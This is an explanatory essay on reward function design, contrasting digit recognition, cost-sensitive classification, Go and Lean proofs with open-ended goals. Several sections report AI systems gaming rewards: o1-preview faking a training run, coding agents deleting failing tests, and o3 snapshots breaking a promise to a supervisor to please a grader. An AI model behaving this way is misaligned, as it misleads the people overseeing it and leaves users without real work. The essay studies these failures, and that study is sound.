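# Reward function design for learned systems: why a simple reward works for digit recognition and fails for management

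## What is a reward function, and what does a learned system do with it?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does or brings about. Engineers use one when they cannot program a behaviour directly. They let the system act, compute the number, and run an algorithm that adjusts the system so that higher numbers become more likely. Researchers have taught robots to walk this way by rewarding forward motion, and AI companies now use the same kind of training for language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants). How well the training works depends on how closely the number matches what the designers wanted. A close match is easy to get for some tasks, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that achieves it for running a shop or a hospital ward.

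Training changes the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy can be a table with two rows or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the loop in which it operates. At each step, the system receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. For a task that ends at step T, the return is G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T.

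### A robot that collects cans

The chapter's running example is a robot that picks up empty drink cans in an office. Its state is just its battery level, high or low. On a high battery it can search for cans, or stand still and wait for people to bring them. On a low battery it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

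The chapter leaves the probabilities as letters, but a few invented numbers let us work the example by hand. Suppose a step of searching finds 2 cans on average and a step of waiting brings in half a can. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it low one time in five. A search that starts on a low battery drains it completely half the time, and the robot then collects nothing on that step. A robot that waits on a high battery earns half a can per step forever, so in the policies worth comparing, the robot always searches when the battery is high. They differ in what the robot does when the battery is low.

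| On a low battery the robot… | Long-run reward per 100 steps | The same, if a rescue costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| searches | 129 | 171 |
| waits | 50 | 50 |
| recharges | 167 | 167 |

Recharging is the best choice in the middle column, even though the trip to the charger earns nothing and waiting immediately earns half a can. Training uses the return because an algorithm that maximized only the next reward would leave the robot standing in a corridor with a low battery indefinitely.

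The robot learns to recharge by trial and error, without being told that recharging is correct. At the start, its policy may be close to random. As the robot tries different actions, the algorithm makes an action somewhat more likely in a given state when high returns have followed it there, and less likely when low returns have. After enough rounds, the policy settles on searching and recharging, provided the robot has tried recharging often enough for its advantage to show.

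The right-hand column shows the result if the designer forgets the penalty for rescues. The best policy is then never to recharge. The battery dies about 14 times in every 100 steps, a person carries the robot back each time, and the robot collects slightly more cans than it did with the penalty. The algorithm worked correctly, but the reward counted cans and left out the staff's time.

### Getting the answer and getting a score

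The robot learns by reinforcement learning, so the only feedback it receives is a score for the action it took. In supervised learning, the system receives the right answer for each training example. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab compare the feedback in reinforcement learning to a grade on a test. A student who has only the grade knows how well the test went but cannot work out what the answers should have been.

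In *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings* (2020), a robot that feeds people looks at an image of a piece of food, chooses one of a fixed set of ways to pick it up, and records 0 for a success or 1 for a failure. If there were six ways, a supervised learner would see six numbers after every attempt, one for each way, but the robot ordinarily sees only the number for the way it tried. Researchers call this one-step setting a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. A learner in this setting must sometimes try methods it is unsure about to find out how good they are. *Towards Domain Adaptive Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) points out that when such a learner chooses badly, it finds out that it was wrong but not what would have been right.

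The 0 and 1 in the feeding example are losses, numbers that training is designed to lower. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms, except that designers minimise a loss and maximise a reward. To convert between them in supervised learning, let y be the correct label for some input and a the system's answer.

- Loss: L(a) = 0 if a = y, and 1 otherwise.
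- Reward: R(a) = −L(a), which is 0 for the correct answer and −1 for any other.

Adding 1 to every entry doesn't change which answer is best, and it gives the form in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), where the correct label earns 1 and every other label earns 0. Most real classifiers output a probability for each label instead of a single answer. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Reversing the sign gives a reward, log p, which is highest when p is 1.

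The task also ends after one step. The system's answer doesn't affect which training image comes next, so the return has a single term. Supervised learning is therefore the special case of the reward problem in which the designers know the reward for every possible answer and no answer has later consequences. For handwritten digits, they can list all the rewards in a table.

### What the designers want and what they measure

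The designers' true objective is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the measurable score they use in its place. For the can robot with the forgotten penalty, the proxy was the number of cans collected, and the true objective was something like a tidy office with little bother to the people in it.

Rudner and Toner add another level, the system's actual behaviour. In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time and without breaking anything. The reward function may encourage the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour in a real kitchen may match neither the designer's goal nor the reward function. They argue that the usual design of learning algorithms requires people to specify a simplified proxy for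 what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex.

Some proxies go wrong because the designer tried to help the learner by rewarding a method. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, even though good players usually capture them, because the program might find ways to take pieces while losing the game. It recommends rewarding the win and leaving the method to the learner. Designers can do this in chess because the rules define a win.

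Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is raising the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes to clean. In a subtler example, the robot is rewarded for using bleach, because a robot that does more cleaning ordinarily uses more of it. The robot can then earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

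The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* credits the usual wording of the law to Hoskin in 1996. The economist Charles Goodhart had already written in 1984 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare the system with. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines it as occurring when pursuit of the proxy takes a system outside a range of reference behaviour and it does worse on the true objective. This fits the bleach example, since bleach use was linked to cleanliness until a robot had an incentive to break that link. Learning the proxy from data, as with a reward model that predicts how people would judge a result,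 does not help by itself. Skalse and colleagues warn in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* that a learned proxy can also overlook side effects.

### Reward need not become the goal

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained system "wants" reward, based on how reward changes the system. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The update strengthens whatever processing led up to the press, and that processing was about rubbish and bins, not the button. Even if the network later comes to represent the fact that the button causes the updates, the robot will not necessarily press it.

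Turner disputes the claim that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce systems that aim at reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in the building, then training favours reaching red things exactly as much as getting reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly care about other things.

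He now thinks systems that aim at reward itself are more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have processing about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce such systems spontaneously.

The most direct test so far comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run and further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other,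 they swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. Then they set a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but can finish only by breaking that promise.

The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The team ran a similar comparison on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models' tendency to follow the grader's preferences grew over the run, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and the company, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

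This is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only builds habits and that the trained model ignores it. It does not settle Turner's narrower prediction, which concerns a system that, across many kinds of task, reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one, and that tries to interfere with the reward signal. The late copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty usually kept its promise instead of finishing the task, as such a system would. But keeping a promise does not interfere with the reward signal, and the team suspects that the documents made honesty more prominent for every copy. Højmark and colleagues also do not try to distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, and the snapshots had received no safety training. It seems safe to say that a system's goal cannot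 be inferred from its reward function. Whether the two coincide depends on the system and can change during training.

### Two ways to go wrong

A trained system can therefore fail its designers even when the reward is right. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. Either the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want, or the system learns a goal that agreed with the reward in training but differs from it in other situations. The second is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

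The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an example of each. In one experiment, the reward was wrong, and AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. In another, the reward was fine. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so going to that place earned as much reward as pursuing the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Perfect labels do not rule this out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that a system trained on labels that are always correct might learn to give correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give, since both policies are optimal in training.

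The first possibility, a wrong reward, is a risk for management but not for digit recognition. A digit classifier may still learn an odd shortcut, but it was trained on the right reward. A manager's reward may be wrong before any learning starts, and better learning does not correct it. Amodei and colleagues write that maximising a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

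### Training on a score and being told a score

So far, the score has been used to train a system. People also give finished models objectives in plain language, such as making a program faster, getting tests to pass, or earning as much as possible. The model then receives no reward and its network usually doesn't change, but the results can look much the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script does. After a few failed attempts, according to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, o1-preview made the script copy an existing reference model and add a little random noise to simulate the training it had skipped.

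That post argues for distinguishing the two situations and reserves "reward hacking" for the one in training. Showing that a model exploited a wrong training reward requires knowing both the reward it trained on and the one its developers should have used, while cheating on an instructed task can be seen in the model's behavior. A bad training reward can lead to flattery without any cheating on a set task. The post also reports that models can learn to cheat from training with perfect outcome labels, or from documents about reward hacking. METR interprets cheating in its tests as a sign that the model learned to cheat for reward in training. This is plausible, but the tests alone do not establish it.

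Much current writing uses "reward hacking" both for systems trained on a flawed reward and for systems given a flawed objective in their instructions. The broad definition covers both, since in each case a system raises a measurable score at the expense of what people wanted. But the evidence from each supports different conclusions. When a language model reads "maximise profit" in its instructions and starts to cheat suppliers, the result shows what an existing model, with all its earlier training, does with a crude objective. Learning what a system would become after long training on the profit figure itself requires a separate experiment.

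## Why is the reward for digit recognition so easy to write?

MNIST is the best-known dataset for training a system to read handwritten digits. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues describe it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). They mixed digits written by Census Bureau employees with digits written by high-school students because the employees' writing was much easier to read. The dataset has 60,000 small grey images for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9.

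### The whole reward in 25 kilobytes

A lookup-table reward is one that designers can write out in full by listing the reward for each possible answer to each training input. For MNIST, the table has a row for each training image and a column for each digit, which makes 60,000 × 10 = 600,000 entries. Each row has a 1 in the column of the correct digit and 0s in the other nine.

The table holds less information than its size suggests, because each label determines a whole row. Picking one digit out of ten equally likely ones takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the labels hold about 60,000 × 3.32 ≈ 199,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The training images take up about 24 megabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Apart from the labels, the designers need only the 1-or-0 rule. An open-ended goal is harder to write down partly because it has no fixed list of inputs to go through.

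### One image, two rewards

A sloppy 4 whose top has nearly closed looks like a 9. A half-trained network might give it the probabilities in the third column below, and a small adjustment to the network might change them to those in the last column.

| Answer | Reward in the table | Probability now | Probability after a small adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
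| the other eight digits together | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the network answers with its most probable digit, it answers 9 and earns 0. After the adjustment it has improved, but it still answers 9 and earns 0. The reward stays at 0 until the 4 becomes more probable than the 9, then jumps to 1. This is a problem because neural networks learn in small steps. The training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the score, and here it would have no effect.

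Cross-entropy does respond to the adjustment, falling from −log 0.30 = 1.204 to −log 0.31 = 1.171. In the usual design, the network's last step turns ten raw scores into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the probability minus the table entry. The slope is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 for the 4 and 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 for the 9, so training raises the 4's score, lowers the 9's, and barely changes the rest. According to LeCun and colleagues, smooth losses are useful because a smooth function is usually much easier to minimise than one that changes in jumps.

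Reinforcement learning avoids the jumps in another way. The network picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, so its average reward on this image is 0.30, which rises with even small improvements. But learning digits this way is slow. In MathWorks' *Why Solving Classification Using Reinforcement Learning Is Not Recommended*, a small network that learned from 0/1 rewards took about half an hour and some 300,000 guesses to reach 90% accuracy. Training the same network on the labels takes less than a minute. MathWorks attributes most of the difference to the information that a reward of 0 leaves out.

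The average reward also gives little weight to hard images. If p is the probability of the correct answer, reinforcement learning raises p while cross-entropy training raises log p. The slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, so an image with p = 0.01 gets a hundred times the weight it would get under the plain average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compared the two on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Cross-entropy training improved steadily, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the 0/1 reward made hardly any progress, even with a very large number of guesses per image. Reweighting the same kind of guesses to approximate log p brought the network close to the cross-entropy result. A right-or-wrong check can therefore be enough if the algorithm can make many guesses and weights them well.

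Cross-entropy also encourages accurate probabilities, which matter once somebody has to act on the answers. Suppose 100 scrawls look identical, but 70 were meant as a 4 and 30 as a 9. If the network gives the 4 a probability of p and the 9 the rest, its average reward under the 0/1 rule is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, so the rule rewards complete certainty. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest at p = 0.7, the true frequency. Real networks don't always end up with accurate probabilities, and engineers often correct them after training, but cross-entropy at least pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies.

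### Five properties of the task

Digit recognition has five properties that together make the table possible and safe to train on.

1. There are few possible answers. Ten columns are few enough to fill in. This helps but is not essential, since games, proofs and computer programs have far too many possible answers to list and can still be easy to score.
2. There is one right answer, and people agree on it. Two strangers who label the same digit will almost always write the same number, so it hardly matters whom the designers hire.
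3. The check is immediate. In the MathWorks example, a single line of code compares the answer with the label. Nobody has to wait a year to find out whether "7" was a good decision.
4. The answer does not change the next image, so there is nothing like the can-collecting robot's flat battery to plan for.
5. The system cannot influence the score. The labels sit in a file that training never alters, and the network can only produce ten numbers. It has no way to hide an image, swap a label or persuade the person who wrote it.

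Agreement is the property researchers have measured most directly. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and showed flagged examples to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. In MNIST, the algorithm flagged 100 of the 10,000 test labels and the reviewers rejected 15, or 0.15% of the test set. This is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the labels the algorithm passed. If the training labels are similarly accurate, about 90 of the 60,000 training rows have the 1 in the wrong column.

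The error rate was higher in other tables of labels, at 0.54% for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten categories) and nearly 6% for ImageNet. For about 600 of the ImageNet images, most reviewers thought that the given label and the algorithm's suggestion both applied, so there was no single right answer to record.

Even a lookup-table reward can be a proxy for correctness, because some of the labels in the table are wrong. On mislabelled test images, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned systematic mistakes in the labelling. The effect was too small to change the models' overall ranking on the datasets as they stood. In digit recognition, the number of wrong labels limits the effect, since a network's answers can't create more of them.

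### What the table leaves open

The table does not include new images, so a system could memorise all 60,000 rows, earn the maximum reward and still be useless on digits written later. The reward alone would not show whether a system had memorised the rows or learned to read digits well.

LeCun and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour program, which is close to pure memorising. It stored every training image and gave each new image the label of the stored images most like it, pixel by pixel. It misread 5.0% of the test images. LeNet-5, a neural network designed to use the fact that a shape stays the same when it moves, misread 0.95%. Both had the same labels, so the improvement came from assumptions about images that the designers built into the network.

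The team could also extend the table without any new labelling. They made 540,000 distorted copies of the training images by shifting, stretching and slanting them, and each copy kept its original label because a slanted 4 is still a 4. This multiplied the number of rows by ten, and LeNet-5's error rate fell to 0.8%. The network still misread 82 test digits. Some were ambiguous, but people could easily read several of the others. When a digit recognizer fails on a new style of handwriting, somebody can look at the image, write down the correct digit and add a row.

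### The digit reader goes to work in a bank

So far, we have counted every mistake equally. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) points out that neural networks are usually trained on this assumption, which ignores how a mistake affects the user. The assumption is harmless on a test set but wrong in a bank, where reading a 1 as a 7 costs six cents at the end of an amount and $6,000 in the thousands column.

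LeCun and colleagues built LeNet-5 into a machine that reads the amounts on cheques. The machine estimated the probability that its best reading was right, and if that was below a threshold, it rejected the cheque and passed it to a human operator. For the bank, the machine was worth having if it read 50% of cheques correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong.

The costs determine the threshold. Suppose a misread cheque costs the bank $50, a human reading costs $0.50, and the human is always right.

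| | The machine's reading is right | The machine's reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the reading | $0 | $50 |
| Send the cheque to a person | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Let c be the probability that the reading is right. Accepting it costs 50 × (1 − c) dollars on average, and sending it to a person costs $0.50. Accepting is cheaper when 50 × (1 − c) < 0.50, which means c > 0.99. The bank should reject every reading with less than 99% confidence. Even a reading that is 97% likely to be right would cost $1.50 on average to accept, three times the price of a human check.

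The $50 is invented, and the bank's standard suggests a lower figure. Out of 100 cheques, a machine that just meets the standard saves 51 human readings and makes one mistake. If this was the break-even point and the machine cost little to run, a mistake cost about as much as 51 readings, or $25.50 at $0.50 each. The finished system exceeded the standard. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The previous system also got 1% wrong but rejected 31%.

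Researchers call such a table a cost matrix. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes a version in which each row is an answer, each column is a true class, and an extra row can hold the cost of answering "unknown". For ten digits, a matrix with that extra row has 11 × 10 = 110 entries. If the entries are 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, the average cost is the ordinary error rate. With any other numbers, the rule is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that this can mean acting on an answer that is probably false.

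His example is credit card fraud, where the entries depend on the size of the purchase. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these numbers, the card company should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 purchase once it passes about 15%. Four short formulas replace the fixed table of costs. The $20 for annoyance is a guess, and a company that got it badly wrong would refuse the wrong customers.

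People make mistakes even in very small cost tables. A well-known German dataset on bank loans comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two cases. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table counts lost profit as an expense but doesn't count earned profit as a gain. This error misstates how much the bank makes, but it doesn't affect the decisions, because under either version the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six.

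### Costs during training or afterwards?

Designers who know the costs can build them into the loss, so that the network trains on what its users care about. Or they can train on plain cross-entropy and apply the costs afterward to the network's probabilities, as in the bank example. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Misaligned by Design* and found that the second worked better, even though the first seems closer to the true objective.

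Their main case is pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences a patient, while a missed case can be fatal, so they assumed that missing pneumonia was 99 times as bad. They trained one set of networks with a loss that weighted pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as others. They trained the other set on plain cross-entropy, then adjusted its output by replacing q, the predicted probability of pneumonia, with 99q / (99q + 1 − q), which turns a 5% chance into 84%. They repeated the comparison for three other chest conditions and for two categories in the CIFAR photograph collections. In each case, they trained five networks per method and judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only the first set had trained on.

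| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss with costs in training | Loss with costs applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (shadows on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

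Applying the costs after training gave better results in every row. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five networks trained on the plain loss beat the best of the five trained on the weighted loss. The gains in decisions were smaller. The team's measure of how useful the classifications were rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of the loss in training. The loss determines which answer the network gives, based on what it has learned, and how much the network gains by learning more. Heavy weights lead to the right answer given what the network has learned, but they reduce the gain from learning more. Under the 99-to-1 loss, the best output for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 99%, and for a patient with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. These outputs are nearly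 the same, so the network gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart.

For example, suppose that a network rates a group of patients at 50% and could learn to split them into equal halves at 10% and 90%. The split would lower the average loss by 0.37 under plain cross-entropy, but only by about 0.017, a twentieth as much, under the weighted loss with the weights scaled to the same total. This is reasonable for the immediate decision, since a doctor who fears a missed case 99 times as much as a false alarm would act on both halves. But the X-ray features that separate 10% from 90% presumably also help to separate patients at 0.5% from patients at 2%, and the doctor would act only on the second group.

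The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. At extreme probabilities the weighted loss gives a larger reward for learning than the plain loss does, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might do better on tasks where the early learning is very easy. The shortage of pneumonia images may also have contributed to the pneumonia result. Only about 0.3% of the training images (roughly 200) showed pneumonia, and the weighting gave them nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the network may have learned their quirks. The shortage can't be the full explanation, because the photograph collections have equal numbers of each category and showed larger gains.

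Elkan recommended in 2001, before the experiment, that designers of two common kinds of classifier train on the data as it stands and then work out the best decisions from the predicted probabilities. He expected that building the costs into training would make little difference, whereas Autor and colleagues found that it could do harm. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, demonstrates Elkan's approach on the German loan data. Whoever is right about the harm, this approach lets the bank move the threshold without retraining if its costs change.

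Autor and colleagues studied only single classifications, not settings in which one decision affects the next. Accounting for how bad each outcome would be after the model has made its predictions also requires a model that can assign a probability to every relevant outcome, and someone who can judge how bad each one would be.

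## Is a hard problem always hard to reward?

The board game Go is far harder than reading digits, but its reward is simpler to write. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 19 × 19 = 361 points, and at the end the rules determine who won. Each point is empty, black or white, so the board has at most 3³⁶¹ ≈ 10¹⁷² arrangements. That is too many to list in a table, and for most of them nobody knows the best move. The designers don't need to know it, because they can give the system 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and let it learn which moves to make through training.

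How hard a task is to do is therefore separate from how hard it is to reward. Mathematical proof is also hard to do but easy to reward, at least when a computer can check the proof. Software is a less clear case.

### Learning Go from who won

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a program called AlphaZero to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It knew only the rules, started with random play, and learned by playing against itself. Its only reward was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

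A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, less than a third of what the label on a digit image carries, and it arrives only after the last move. AlphaZero learns more from it by training a network that takes a position, predicts the final result, v, and assigns a probability to each possible move.

The program is trained on finished games to lower the squared error (z − v)² between the result z and its prediction v. If a kind of position leads to 60 wins and 40 losses in every 100 games, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the squared error is lowest on average when v = 0.2. The program can then judge a position mid-game without playing to the end.

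The network learns its move probabilities from search. Before each move, the program looks ahead along promising lines of play and uses v to evaluate the positions they lead to. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training then uses 0.6 as the target and adjusts the network with cross-entropy, the same loss that digit recognisers use. The search supplies the targets that a human labeller would otherwise have written, and a better network also improves the next search.

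Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength. A beginner who only played champions would get a reward of −1 every time and learn very little.

After eight hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program. The fully trained version won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, another predecessor. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, it won 28 and drew the rest. Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up features that people had chosen, such as piece value, king safety and pawn structure, each with a tuned weight. These features are proxies for winning. AlphaZero didn't need them because it could play enough games to learn directly from whether it won.

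The reward for a game stays this simple only if the designers care only about winning. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) points out that AlphaZero's users must balance the parts of the reward if they also care about the margin of victory. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and an extra 0.02 for each point of a winning margin. A safe move that wins by 1 point 95% of the time earns an average of 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.97. A risky move that wins by 15 points 80% of the time earns an average of 0.80 × 1.30 = 1.04, so the program learns to prefer the risky move and loses more games. Schmidt and colleagues modified the algorithm to need only a ranking of the possible outcomes, and on a sample game it learned optimal play about as fast as AlphaZero.

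### A proof checker as the judge

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its core, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The check does not depend on how anyone found the proof, and it does not require an earlier proof of the theorem.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero and trained using Lean. The state is what remains to prove and what the proof may assume. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. The reward is −1 for each tactic, and the attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out. The return for a simple proof is therefore minus the number of tactics, so training favours short proofs.

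Some tactics split a goal into parts that each need a proof. AlphaProof then counts only the longest branch. If two tactics lead to a split into branches of 3 and 9 tactics, the return is −2 − 9 = −11. If a different split gave two branches of 6 tactics, the total length would be the same but the return would be −2 − 6 = −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages the system to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

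Self-play cannot supply the problems, because mathematics has no single starting position that leads to all of them. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Many translations may have been wrong, but this did little harm in training because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated statement.

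A mistake in translating a problem into formal language would matter a lot to someone who wanted the original problem solved. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each. Together with a second system that handled the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

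Problems that are equally easy to reward can differ in how hard they are to learn. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof eventually solved 76% of those in number theory and 73% of those in algebra, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, even though Lean checks all three in the same way. A system that never finds a proof has no success to learn from, so for hard problems the team generated easier or related variants and trained on those first. This extra training raised the share of Olympiad problems solved from 44% to 58% and used 500 chip-days per problem.

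### The machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026

AI has since moved from competition problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI later retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts responding to the release write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

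In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere, meaning the structure that makes calculus on it possible. One counterexample would disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a separate build report records that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of one counterexample. The papers make further claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

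These results show how much AI has improved in a field where a computer can check the answers, but not how the models learned, since Lean can check a proof from a system that never trained on it. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, so the model's ability was not limited to formal proofs.

Lean also checks only the statement in the code. According to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the conjecture itself. If the model were rewarded for each paper with accepted code, such papers would get the full reward.

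The checker can be wrong too. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, an error that could let the checker accept an invalid proof, and recommends extra tests before trusting AI-written code. Lean also has a placeholder that lets people leave part of a proof for later. AlphaProof's training environment rejects any tactic that relies on it, because otherwise the system could have earned its reward without finishing the proof.

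These problems are fixable, since a mathematician can read a theorem's statement in much less time than its proof, and programmers can repair a bug in the checker. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is harder to reward. Lean provides no reward for mathematical taste, interestingness or beauty, which Hubert and colleagues call an open research question.

### Tests cover part of what a user wants

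Programmers test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Tests are quick and take little computation, so they make a convenient reward for training a model to write code. But a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. If a sorting program has 20 tests, a program can pass them all by storing the 20 expected answers, without being able to sort. Even code that solves the problem properly can pass every test and still be slow, insecure, or impossible for anyone else to maintain.

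A table of digit labels is also finite, but the digit reader can only output a digit, so it can't change the table. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) often works on the same computer as the tests, so it may be able to change them. *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how often models exploit tests, gives the example of an agent that deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

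Training can make rare cheating common. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 0.5% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%. The tests give both the same reward, so two out of three rewarded attempts are cheats, and training reinforces the behavior that produced them. On an easy problem that the model solves honestly 90% of the time, the same 1% rate of cheating would hardly matter.

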